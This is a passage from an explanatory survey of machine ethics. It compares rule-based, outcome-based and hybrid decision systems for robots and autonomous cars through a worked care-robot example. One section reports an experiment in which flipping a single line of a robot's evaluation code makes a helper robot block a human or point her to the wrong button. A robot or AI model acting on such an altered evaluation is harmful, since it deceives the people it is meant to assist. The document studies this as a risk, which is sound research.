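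Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, included the priority from the start. Their agent, Ethan, chooses between plans for an uncrewed aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A separate planning system proposes the plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it affects (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). For example, a label can record what kind of collision might happen, or that the plan breaks the rules of the air.

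Ethan also has an *ethical policy*, which ranks the principles by how bad it is to violate them. The ranking must be total, meaning that it covers every pair of principles, although two can tie. Suppose the policy treats hitting a person as worse than hitting an empty car, and hitting an empty car as worse than breaking a rule of the air. If the aircraft can land on a crowded road, on an empty car or in a field where landing breaks the rules, it chooses the field, or the car if the field is unavailable. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this with systems that only label each choice as ethical or unethical, and so cannot help choose between options that are all unethical.

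The team then used *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and tests a property on each. The main property was that if Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle, every other available plan is worse. This gives much more assurance than a set of test scenarios, since it covers every run of the agent within the model. The tool checks the actual program the agent will run, and does so before use, so it does not slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends the method for autonomous systems.

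In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe how they checked a similar agent that followed Asimov's laws. The agent chose between two or three tasks, such as different points at which a robot could intercept a person walking towards danger. For each law, the environment could rate either task in a pair as better or both as equal, and the model checker went through every combination of these ratings. It confirmed, for instance, that the robot broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second.

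Proofs of this kind assume that the planning system finds the good plans and labels them correctly. They also take the ranking as given, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that they did not check whether theirs matched the values of the people affected. The care robot's policy could rank overriding a competent refusal as worse than leaving somebody at risk, or the reverse. Both policies would pass model checking, although the robot would accept the refusal under the first and call the nurse under the second.

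### Conflicts, exceptions and vague terms

Critics of rule-based systems often point to conflicts between rules. A ranking and a learned principle both address these conflicts, but to different degrees. Ethan's policy treats each principle as either violated or not, so a slight breach of a high-ranking principle counts as worse than a severe breach of a lower one, unless the designer splits each principle into several by severity. MedEthEx has a scale for severity, so a large loss of benefit can outweigh a mild intrusion when a small loss would not, but it needs agreed verdicts for every kind of dilemma. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons count it as an advantage that designers can choose different duties for each domain, but the designer then has to repeat the work for each one.

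Another worry is that a list of rules can never anticipate every exception. The care robot's rule about refusals should not apply if the patient refuses because he believes the pills are poisoned. One solution is to use a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. The robot first concludes that it should accept the refusal, then withdraws that conclusion when it learns what the patient believes. Similarly, when a new case in GenEth contradicts the old ones, the ethicist must add the feature that the rules missed.

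Both replies work only after somebody has noticed the exception, and designers can overlook one in rules they wrote. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home system that they expected to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night. The system followed a version of the principle of double effect, under which a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. Dennis and Fisher had scored using electricity for the lights as slightly bad, and people needed the light to get out, so the system ruled out evacuating them.

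A system's users might well approve such rules without spotting the problem, so Dennis and Fisher conclude that users' approval is not enough. They recommend also checking the system against scenarios in which the right answer is clear, for example by confirming that it always evacuates the house in a fire. This guards well against errors that someone can describe in advance. It is less useful for an agent whose circumstances keep changing, and Nallur noted in 2020 that model checkers could not handle such changes in real time.

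Vague terms are harder to handle because a program needs a definite value for each, and terms like "serious harm" and "competent" have no sharp boundaries. MedEthEx gets a value by asking the user about the case and turning the answers into a score for each duty. This helps people apply the terms consistently and lets others inspect and dispute where the boundary is drawn, which they can rarely do with a doctor's intuition. But the questions are also vague, since the user must still decide whether the patient's understanding is "sufficient".

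Small differences in coding can also reverse the result. On the MedEthEx scale, −2 for nonmaleficence means that an option will *likely* cause severe, preventable harm. A 20% chance is not likely in the ordinary sense, so one person might code the patient's risk as 0 and another as −1 or −2. If the refusal is not fully autonomous and no other benefit is at stake, the robot accepts it under the first coding and calls the nurse under the others.

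The Andersons think that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree, and that an advisory program can leave hard cases to its user. This is sensible for MedEthEx, because its user is a health worker who has to decide anyway. The care robot cannot hand over a hard case so easily, because calling the nurse is one of the two options in dispute. If it calls the nurse in every unclear case, it in effect overrides every unclear refusal.

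## Outcomes as a program compares them

A rule about "serious harm" requires somebody to decide whether a 20% chance of harm counts as serious. An outcome-based system avoids that decision by multiplying the 20% by a number for how bad the harm would be. Somebody still has to supply that number, and most objections to these systems concern either the number or how the program uses it.

### Four parts and a formula

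An outcome-based system has four parts:

- a list of options
- a prediction of what each option would lead to, often with probabilities
- a utility for each predicted result, meaning a number for how good or bad it is
- a choice rule, which picks an option on the basis of these numbers

The most common choice rule is to maximise *expected utility*. For an action *a*, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

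where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is its utility. The program works out this total for each option and picks the highest.

Suppose the care robot's designer values serious harm at −10 and the absence of harm at 0. Accepting the refusal carries a 20% chance of serious harm, so it scores 0.2 × −10 = −2. Calling the nurse carries a 5% chance, which gives −0.5, but it also overrides the patient's choice. If the designer subtracts a penalty *w* for overriding that choice, calling scores −0.5 − *w*. The robot calls the nurse if *w* is below 1.5 and accepts the refusal if it is above 1.5.

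Nobody has measured *w*. A weight of 1.5 means that overriding one competent refusal is as bad as adding 15 percentage points to somebody's risk of serious harm. The threshold also depends on the other figures. It doubles to 3 if the designer values the harm at −20, and drops to 0.5 if the risk of accepting the refusal is 10% instead of 20%.

The same numbers can give a different answer under a different choice rule. The *maximin* rule compares only the worst result of each option and picks the least bad. If the robot accepts the refusal, the worst result is −10. If it calls, the worst result is −10 − *w*, because the patient may come to harm even after the robot has overridden him. Maximin therefore accepts the refusal for any positive *w*. This leaves the patient with four times the risk, despite the reputation of worst-case rules for caution, because maximin treats a 5% chance and a 20%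 chance alike. If the nurse could remove the risk completely, maximin would call unless *w* was above 10.

*Minimax regret* is a compromise. An option's regret is how much worse its result is than the best result any option would have given in the same case. Suppose that out of 100 such patients, 80 would be fine either way, five would come to harm either way, and the nurse would save the other 15. Accepting is a mistake only with those 15, where its regret is 10 − *w*. Calling is a mistake with the other 85, where its regret is *w*. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smaller, so the robot calls if *w* is below 5.

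| Choice rule | The robot calls the nurse if | At *w* = 1 | At *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | *w* is below 1.5 | Calls | Accepts |
| Maximin | never, for any positive *w* | Accepts | Accepts |
| Minimax regret | *w* is below 5 | Calls | Calls |

A good argument for expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility. But the theorem concerns one chooser's preferences, and it does not establish which utilities a robot should have or how to combine the interests of several people.

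### Jeremy's arithmetic

Bentham's utilitarianism measures utility as pleasure. For each person an action affects, a full calculation needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (for example, on a scale from 2 to −2), its duration (perhaps in days), and its probability. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

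Jeremy, the Andersons' first program, uses a shorter version. Its user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the program turns the levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies each pair and adds up the products for each action. If two actions tie for the highest total, it presents both, since they are equally right under the theory.

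Jeremy has no input for how long the pleasure or displeasure lasts, and this can change its recommendation. Suppose the user enters the patient's harm as "very displeasurable" and "not very likely" if the robot accepts the refusal, and his annoyance at being overruled as "somewhat displeasurable" and "very likely" if it calls. Accepting scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 and calling scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, so Jeremy recommends accepting. If the harm would last 30 days and the annoyance one day, multiplying each score by its duration gives −12 for accepting and −0.8 for calling, which reverses the recommendation.

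The likelihood scale is also too coarse for this case. A 20% risk and a 5% risk both count as "not very likely" and become 0.2. Jeremy's calculation therefore cannot include the main reason for calling the nurse.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine can follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person can, given the same data. A machine calculates exactly, is impartial, and can consider every available action. These advantages apply only after someone has supplied the data, which is the hard part for people and machines alike.

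The team moved on from Bentham's theory for moral reasons. They wanted a theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they thought Bentham's met only the first three conditions. It would allow somebody to kill one unimportant person to save five important ones. It also ignores what people deserve, because it counts only future pleasure, and what people deserve depends on what they have already done.

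Their rule-based programs kept some of the arithmetic. When MedEthEx scores an option on a duty such as beneficence, a single number represents the intensity, the duration and the number of people affected.

### Robots that simulate before they move

Jeremy's user supplies the predictions, but a robot that acts alone has to make its own. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos made an early proposal for such a robot, a household machine that uses decision theory to choose actions that promote human well-being.

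Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a working version with a much simpler idea of well-being. Their robot has a *consequence engine*, a simulator containing a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. Before the robot moves, the engine runs each possible move in simulation and scores the results for danger. In the paper's example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into a hole. A person is walking towards the hole, and the robot has four possible moves:

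| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Here the robot's moves differ in how dangerous they are to the person, so it chooses the least dangerous one. It goes ahead right, taking a small risk to prevent a large harm. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it would choose a move that was safe for itself.

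The team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks for the experiments. One, A, had the consequence engine, and another, H, stood in for the human. H moved in a straight line and could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. But H swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

A's engine ran every half second. The simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 moves. The team used a formula instead of the four-row table. It scored each move by how close it took A to its goal and, when somebody was in danger, to them. The simulator ran on a laptop outside the robot, and an overhead tracking system supplied the positions. The team had programmed the hole into the model in advance, so A could not have responded to a new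 one.

When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When one H headed for the hole, A intercepted H in every run and then went on to its own goal.

In the third experiment, two H robots started at the same distance from the hole and both headed for it. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including three (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. In the blog post *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) described one of the failures as "really great dithering". The engine favoured neither H, so A headed for both at once and reached neither in time.

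Winfield and colleagues attributed the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same places or times, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one H first, and A went to that one. The team chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

Their restraint is understandable, but it obscures a simpler fault, which is that the robot did not stick to a choice. Under Bentham's theory, it doesn't matter which of two equal people the robot saves, but saving one is much better than saving none. Picking one H by any method, even a coin toss, and sticking to it would probably have beaten the 14 runs without a rescue. Instead, the engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last choice, and A's weighted formula pulled it towards both victims. The dilemma therefore shows less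 about the difficulty of ethics than about the need for an outcome-based agent to commit to a plan.

A year later, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so they could check it formally. They replaced the weighted formula with an order of priority among those affected. The program keeps the moves with the least total danger to whoever comes first in the order, then narrows these down by the danger to whoever comes next. The ordinary navigation code then picks the remaining move that ends nearest the goal. Under a priority order, no gain to the robot can outweigh a danger to a person. A weighted sum gives the same guarantee only if the designer picks the weights carefully.

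Dennis and colleagues tested this version in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, where each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. Model checking confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, and that a person in danger never fell in if the robot had a clear path to them. The researchers could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

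The same person was always out of the robot's reach. The robot first went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. Dennis and colleagues noted that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. A detail of the navigation code, written without ethics in mind, determined who was at risk.

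### Adding orders and self-preservation

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to two Nao robots, one of which stands in for a human. Their engine considers at most five options rather than every point on a grid. Two are fixed locations, A and B, one of which is dangerous, and the other three are points on the path that the human stand-in seems to be taking. The stand-in can also give the other robot a spoken order to go to A or B.

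The engine gives the human a safety level between 0 and 1 for each option:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the predicted final distance in metres between the human and the dangerous location. The human's safety is about 0.08 at the location, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an option would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or below, that figure is the option's whole score. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's safety, calculated in the same way, and on whether the robot would be obeying an order. Vanderelst and Winfield meant this to reproduce the order of priority in Asimov's three laws.

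They ran four experiments with the same code and plotted five runs of each:

- With no order and nobody in danger, the robot abandoned its dangerous destination and went to the safe one.
- When the human ordered it to the dangerous location, it went there.
- When the human walked towards danger, it intercepted the human, although this took it closer to the danger than the human ever got.
- When it had an order to go elsewhere and the human walked towards danger, it stopped the human first and then carried out the order.

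The results match the laws in every case, but the conditions favored the robot. It walked at up to 8 cm a second and the human stand-in at up to 3 cm, so it could nearly always get there first. Only one human was ever in danger. The engine enforced an option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, to stop the robot from switching back and forth over tiny differences. This rule would not help the robot choose between two equal rescues, since neither would score 0.2 more than the other.

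Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledged that the constants in the safety formula were arbitrary, although they found that other values gave similar behaviour. The choice of constants still has moral consequences. With these constants, a safety level of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm, so a person takes priority over any order if the engine expects them to stop 35 cm from the danger, but not if it expects them to stop 37 cm away.

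Winfield makes modest claims for these robots. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes a suggestion that he could say the robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account, without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered. That seems fair. The experiments show that a simple robot can predict physical harm and act on the prediction in real time. Comparing outcomes becomes harder when the harms are less alike than a collision and a fall.

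### What to count

In a simple dilemma, utility can be the number of people who survive. For real decisions, most people would want to include happiness or well-being, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that different measures can give different answers. One measure is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments. It counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. If the care robot used this measure, the patient's refusal would have no value of its own, so the weight *w* would be zero and the robot would call the nurse every time.

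In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, a defender of outcome-based machines proposes counting preferences instead of pleasure. Pleasure is hard to define for an arbitrary agent without mentioning what that agent wants. Counting preferences also offers a general answer to horror stories about machines that maximise happiness by force, because a machine that satisfies preferences will not create a world nobody wants to live in. Such a machine would also have a reason to follow certain rules if people preferred that it did.

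This works better than pleasure as a measure for the care robot, because a refusal is plainly a preference. But the patient presumably also prefers not to suffer serious harm. The program has to weigh these preferences against each other, which is the problem of *w* again.

Many critics think it is a mistake to give the refusal a weight at all. They regard a competent patient's refusal as a limit on what others may do to him, but once it has a weight, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the designer values the harm at −100, for example because the patient could die, the robot calls the nurse unless *w* is above 15. MedEthEx accepts every fully autonomous refusal, even when the patient will probably die. A designer can imitate that by making *w* enormous, but the robot is then in effect following a rule.

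Another dispute is whether harm the robot causes should count differently from harm it only allows. The robot does something to the patient if it calls the nurse, but only lets something happen if it accepts the refusal. *Utility functions for human-robot interaction*, a 2022 paper, proposes a utility that includes the robot's responsibility for the state of affairs. If a designer counted allowed harm at half its value, the threshold for *w* would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. The essay on Reducing Suffering rejects such distinctions, arguing that victims care about what happens to them and not about an agent's motives. That argument is stronger for motives than for actions, since many patients would mind being overruled even if they came to no harm.

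### Adding across people

A call can also affect other patients. Suppose *w* is 1, so that calling scores −1.5, accepting scores −2, and the robot calls. Now suppose the call makes six other patients wait a little longer for their tea, which the designer values at −0.1 each. Calling now scores −2.1, so the robot accepts the refusal, and a man at risk of serious harm goes without help because six others would have waited slightly longer for tea.

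Each number looks reasonable, so the problem comes from adding them. A program could avoid it by comparing the largest loss to any one person, or by ranking serious harm above inconvenience, as the priority order of Dennis and colleagues ranks danger to one party above danger to another. But a rule that never adds would also treat injuring one person the same as injuring a hundred, and few people would accept that.

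Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, defends adding with an example. Two self-driving cars that can communicate are in adjacent lanes, with five people in car A and one in car B. A car with a human driver swerves towards A. If A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, the crash will harm more than five people. If B drives off the road, A can move into its lane, and perhaps only B's passenger will come to harm. Della Foresta concludes that B is obliged to leave the road.

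For Della Foresta, the great advantage of this approach is that it always gives an answer. Kant's test cannot decide between two conflicting maxims, and an unsupervised machine cannot just stop and report an error. A theory with only one basic value has no such conflicts.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. Ties remain, as Jeremy's double recommendations and the two H robots show. More importantly, the program avoids the conflict between protecting a patient and respecting his choice only because somebody has already settled it by choosing *w*. The car example avoids this difficulty because every loss in it is of the same kind, an injured or dead passenger. But the objection that persuaded the Andersons to give up on Jeremy still applies, since B's passenger has done nothing to put anyone else in danger. The reply on Reducing Suffering would be that if people do not want machines to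 sacrifice bystanders, a machine that counts preferences will not do it. This protects the passenger only as long as the preferences against the sacrifice outweigh those in favour.

### How far ahead to look

Looking ten seconds ahead is enough for a robot near a hole, but the effects of a missed dose can take weeks to appear, and those of overruling a patient may take longer. Suppose overruling the patient makes him less willing to report his symptoms over the following year, and the designer values this loss at −2. With *w* at 1, calling scores −1.5 if the robot looks one day ahead, which is better than accepting, and −3.5 if it looks a year ahead, which is worse.

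Critics conclude that an outcome-based machine would have to be nearly omniscient. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that some results would have happened whatever the agent did, so even afterwards it can be unclear what an action caused. Della Foresta replies that critics overstate how much information a moral decision needs. The machine has to do at least as well as a human, and people act on expected consequences without knowing everything. Like people, machines could use shortcuts, such as focusing on their immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects.

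The comparison with people is a good answer to the demand for omniscience, but discounting is harder to defend. If a distant effect is uncertain, its low probability already reduces its share of the total. Discounting it again treats a harm as less bad because it comes later. With a 90% discount, the patient's loss of trust shrinks from −2 to −0.2, which brings the score for calling to −1.7, so the robot calls. The discount therefore determines the robot's choice, even if the designer thinks of it as a way to save computation.

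Shortcuts also make outcome-based programs harder to distinguish from rule-based ones. The essay on Reducing Suffering says that computing every consequence would be impractical even for a superintelligent robot, and expects any intelligent outcome-based agent to make rules for itself. On this view, human moral rules are simplified versions of reasoning about outcomes. Such rules are only as good as the evidence that following them leads to good results, which someone has to collect.

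Expected utility may itself be such a shortcut. Kuipers (2016) classes decision theory as a heuristic, a practical approximation to an ideal that nobody can compute, because it is manageable only with models far simpler than the world. The consequence engine fits this description well, since it assumes that people walk in straight lines.

### Who sets the values

*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists uses of consequence engines outside ethics, including helping robots move more safely and imitate one another's goals. The engine predicts outcomes in the same way for each use, and only the evaluation of those outcomes differs.

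Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that the evaluation is easy to change. Their game has two Nao robots and two buttons marked on the floor, one of which wins a reward. One robot plays a human who has to guess which button wins, and the other plays an assistant who knows. The assistant can do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It predicts the result of each option for both players.

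With the original evaluation, the assistant left the human alone if she was heading for the right button and pointed to it if she was not. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code, which calculates how desirable each result is. In one version, the assistant ignored the human's interests and went to the winning button itself, blocking her if she was on her way there. In another, a minus sign in front of the desirability made the assistant point her to the wrong button whenever she was about to win.

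Vanderelst and Winfield think that hackers or dishonest manufacturers could exploit this, and they doubt the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a robot able to predict what helps people can also predict what hurts them. The simulator provides that ability, even without any ethical code. Rule-based systems can be abused in the same way, since a program will follow a bad rule or a reversed ranking as reliably as a good one.

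One advantage of explicit weights is that an inspector can find them in the code, ask who chose them and test what happens when they change. A program can instead estimate weights from people's choices or from rewards, but then somebody must decide whose choices count.

Even well-meaning designers will disagree. In Della Foresta's example, the plan works only if both cars are impartial. If the maker of car B promises customers that the car will always protect its occupants, B stays in its lane and the larger crash happens. Della Foresta proposes that all such machines share an impartial theory, but he leaves open which version.

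To prevent tampering, Vanderelst and Winfield recommend that neither users nor support engineers be able to adjust a robot's ethical settings. For the care robot, this would mean the manufacturer sets one value of *w* for every patient. A patient who would rather take a 20% risk than be overruled would get the same robot as one who would want the nurse at the first sign of danger.

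## Systems that combine rules with outcomes, and what both assume

An outcome-based care robot will overrule any patient if the benefit is large enough, and a rule-based one has no basis for choosing between two options that its rules permit. Many designers therefore combine the approaches, usually by using rules to remove some options and then comparing outcomes to pick the best of the rest. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, describe planners that work within ethical constraints as the state of the art for making a series of decisions under uncertainty.

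Other systems use outcomes only as a fallback, when the rules conflict or give no answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it can be unclear when such a program should switch from rules to outcomes, and that the fallback may recommend something the rules forbid. Removing the forbidden options first prevents that clash, but leaves the program with nothing to choose from if the rules forbid every option.

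### A threshold for the care robot

Suppose the care robot's designer adds the rule "override a refusal only if the risk of harm exceeds 10%". Accepting the refusal carries a 20% risk of harm, so the rule permits both options. The robot then compares outcomes as before, with serious harm valued at −10 and a penalty *w* for overriding the patient, and calls the nurse if *w* is below 1.5. If accepting the refusal carried only an 8% risk, the rule would forbid calling the nurse, and the robot would accept the refusal whatever *w* was.

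How often the rule makes a difference depends on *w*. Let *r* be the risk if the robot accepts, and suppose calling always leaves a 5% risk. Accepting scores −10*r* and calling scores −0.5 − *w*, so calling scores higher on outcomes when *r* is above 0.05 + *w*/10.

| *w* | Outcomes alone: calls if the risk is above | With the 10% rule: calls if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 10% |
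| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |

The rule changes the robot's behaviour only if *w* is below 0.5, so it never affects a decision if the designer keeps *w* at 1. If the designer instead sets *w* to zero, reasoning that the rule now protects refusals, the robot will call whenever the risk is above 10% and the nurse could reduce it at all, even from 20% to 19.9%.

The rule also ignores how bad the harm is. If the patient could die and the designer values this at −100, then at an 8% risk accepting scores −8 and calling scores −5 − *w*. Judged by outcomes alone, calling is better for any *w* below 3, but the rule forbids it. The rule's advantage is that it is easy to state, so a hospital can explain it to patients in advance, while a weight such as *w* = 0.7 would tell most patients little.

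Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues applied rules and outcomes in the same order in a design for armed robots. Their "ethical governor", which they tested in simulation in the late 2000s, sits between a drone's control system and its weapons. It lets an attack proceed only if the attack breaks no prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and at least one rule of engagement requires it. The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least collateral damage. A table sets how much damage is acceptable, from none for the least important targets to a high level for the most important ones. In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural site. In another, it found a release point that spared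 a hospital and an apartment building but might have killed the people in a taxi. The design assumes that the robot can tell soldiers from civilians, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Arkin told Robohub that his group was using a version of the governor in health care.

### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley heading for two people. Someone could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person, or push a bystander in front of it, which would stop it and kill him. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the bystander, although either action would kill one person and save two. According to the doctrine, the death on the side track is a side effect, while the bystander's death is the means of saving the others.

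Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions on an action:

1. The action is not forbidden. The designer supplies the classification of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory.
2. The total utility of its effects, up to a chosen time limit, exceeds a fixed positive amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
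4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

The formal version leaves out the fifth condition, because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is hard to automate. Of the remaining conditions, the ban on forbidden actions is a rule, and the required minimum benefit is a test of outcomes. The conditions on intention and means concern why the agent acts and how its action brings about the result, and assigning a utility to each result does not record either of these.

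Ordinary logic handles statements about knowledge and intention badly. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets a program replace "the knife's owner" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a logic with special symbols for knowing, believing, intending and being obliged, and a theorem prover that blocks such replacements. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists other uses of the same logic, including models of weakness of will and of virtue ethics.

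The program tests whether a bad effect is a means to a good one by removing every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still happens. Without the bystander, the trolley continues and kills the two people, so the program counts his death as a means. Without the person on the side track, the trolley still leaves the main track, so the program counts that death as a side effect.

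Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is far from perfect and gives odd results when the same thing is involved in both effects. The care robot has this problem because calling the nurse both overrides the patient's choice and protects him. Removing him from the description also removes the benefit, so the test would presumably count the overriding as a means, however the nurse went about helping. The test works better if the call also wakes the patient in the next bed. The first patient would get help whether or not that neighbour was there, so waking the neighbour is a side effect.

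In the trolley simulations, each death had a utility of −1, and both actions exceeded the required benefit of 0.5. The researchers also wrote in an obligation to save the two people, from which the program derived an intention to save them. It found no intention to kill anyone in either case. The two actions differed only on the condition about means, which pushing failed. The simulations took a few seconds, and the checks took about one second in total. The formal version gives the doctrine's verdicts on these two textbook cases, but it cannot yet deal with the care robot's 20% and 5% because it cannot represent uncertainty.

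The ban on harmful means may also be too strict. In some trolley cases, most philosophers accept an action even though it uses somebody's death as a means to save others. Frances Kamm's "doctrine of triple effect" permits such an action if the agent does not intend the death. A designer can roughly implement this doctrine by dropping the condition on means and keeping the one on intention.

Intentions can distinguish two machines that do the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car's action meets the conditions of the doctrine of double effect, even if the two cars have the same utilities and options. A critic could reply that the intention is a reason to repair the car, not a reason for it to hit the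 person. That seems right about the crash, but an inspector would still need to know about the intention because it affects how the car will treat dogs in the future.

The inspector also cannot work out the intention from the utilities. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note, winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most people do not intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. Their method therefore needs a system that reveals its intentions and prohibitions. If the system is opaque, the inspector could ask it what it intends, but the check would then depend on an honest answer.

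### A car with constraints and costs

A car on the road can't stop choosing because every option breaks a rule. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, built ethical norms into the controller that steers a car. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the approach, which starts from standard engineering. The controller predicts the car's path a short way ahead and picks the steering commands with the lowest total cost. In a simple version, the cost is

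J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the car and its desired path at moment *i*, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A large C₁ keeps the car close to the path, and a large C₂ keeps the steering gentle. Gerdes and Thornton noticed that minimising a cost has the structure of an outcome-based theory, and a constraint, which excludes some paths altogether, that of a rule.

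The vehicle's designers made avoiding collisions a constraint. They could have given a collision a cost a million times that of a sharp turn, but costs of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme steering. Treating a collision as a cost also obscures the fact that no amount of smooth driving justifies hitting a pedestrian.

The constraints protect pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. They refer to collisions rather than injuries because a car can sort what its sensors detect into these categories but cannot reliably predict injuries. Choosing whom to hit based on predicted injuries could also have perverse results. The transport researcher Noah Goodall described a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the one with the helmet is more likely to survive. Motorcyclists would then have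 a reason not to wear helmets.

Traffic laws look like obvious candidates for constraints, but Gerdes and Thornton argue for treating them as costs, because human drivers do. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle, and Google programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder:

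| Treatment of the lane boundaries | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints on both sides | Stops behind the obstacle and stays there |
| Low cost for crossing the centre line, in a passing zone | Passes on the left if there is no oncoming traffic |
| High cost for crossing the centre line, lower cost for using the shoulder | Passes on the right if the shoulder is safe |

When an obstacle blocks a road with a double yellow line, a car that stops obeys every traffic law but becomes part of a larger obstacle for everyone behind it. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested such choices with a real car on this kind of road. She also used virtue ethics to help set the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying the law.

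If every available path breaks a constraint, the controller replaces the constraints with very large penalties and picks the path with the lowest total. The designer can set these penalties so that hitting a pedestrian carries a larger one than hitting a car. The car therefore follows the rules when it can and compares outcomes when it can't. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that critics of more recent ethical planners find it unclear how designers select the principles and resolve conflicts, though the paper doesn't examine this controller.

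### Whether the two families differ inside a program

If a constraint can be converted into a penalty, a rule may be nothing more than a very large penalty. For example, replacing the rule that the care robot must never override a competent refusal with a penalty *w* of 1,000 gives the same results unless the designer values the harm at worse than about −6,700. On a scale of harm that stops at −100, the robot behaves identically with either. The conversion also works in the other direction, since "choose the option with the highest expected utility" is itself a rule that a programmer can write in one line.

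A large penalty stops working like a hard rule when the program is unsure whether the rule applies. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the patient is competent, and the penalty of 1,000 counts only if he is. The expected penalty is 10, far more than the 1.5 the robot would gain by calling. The robot therefore does not call, and leaves a patient who almost certainly cannot decide for himself at a 20% risk of serious harm. An infinite penalty is worse, because any chance of breaking the rule gives an expected utility of minus infinity, so the program cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 90% chance. With a hard rule, the designer has to decide separately how sure the robot must be that the patient is competent.

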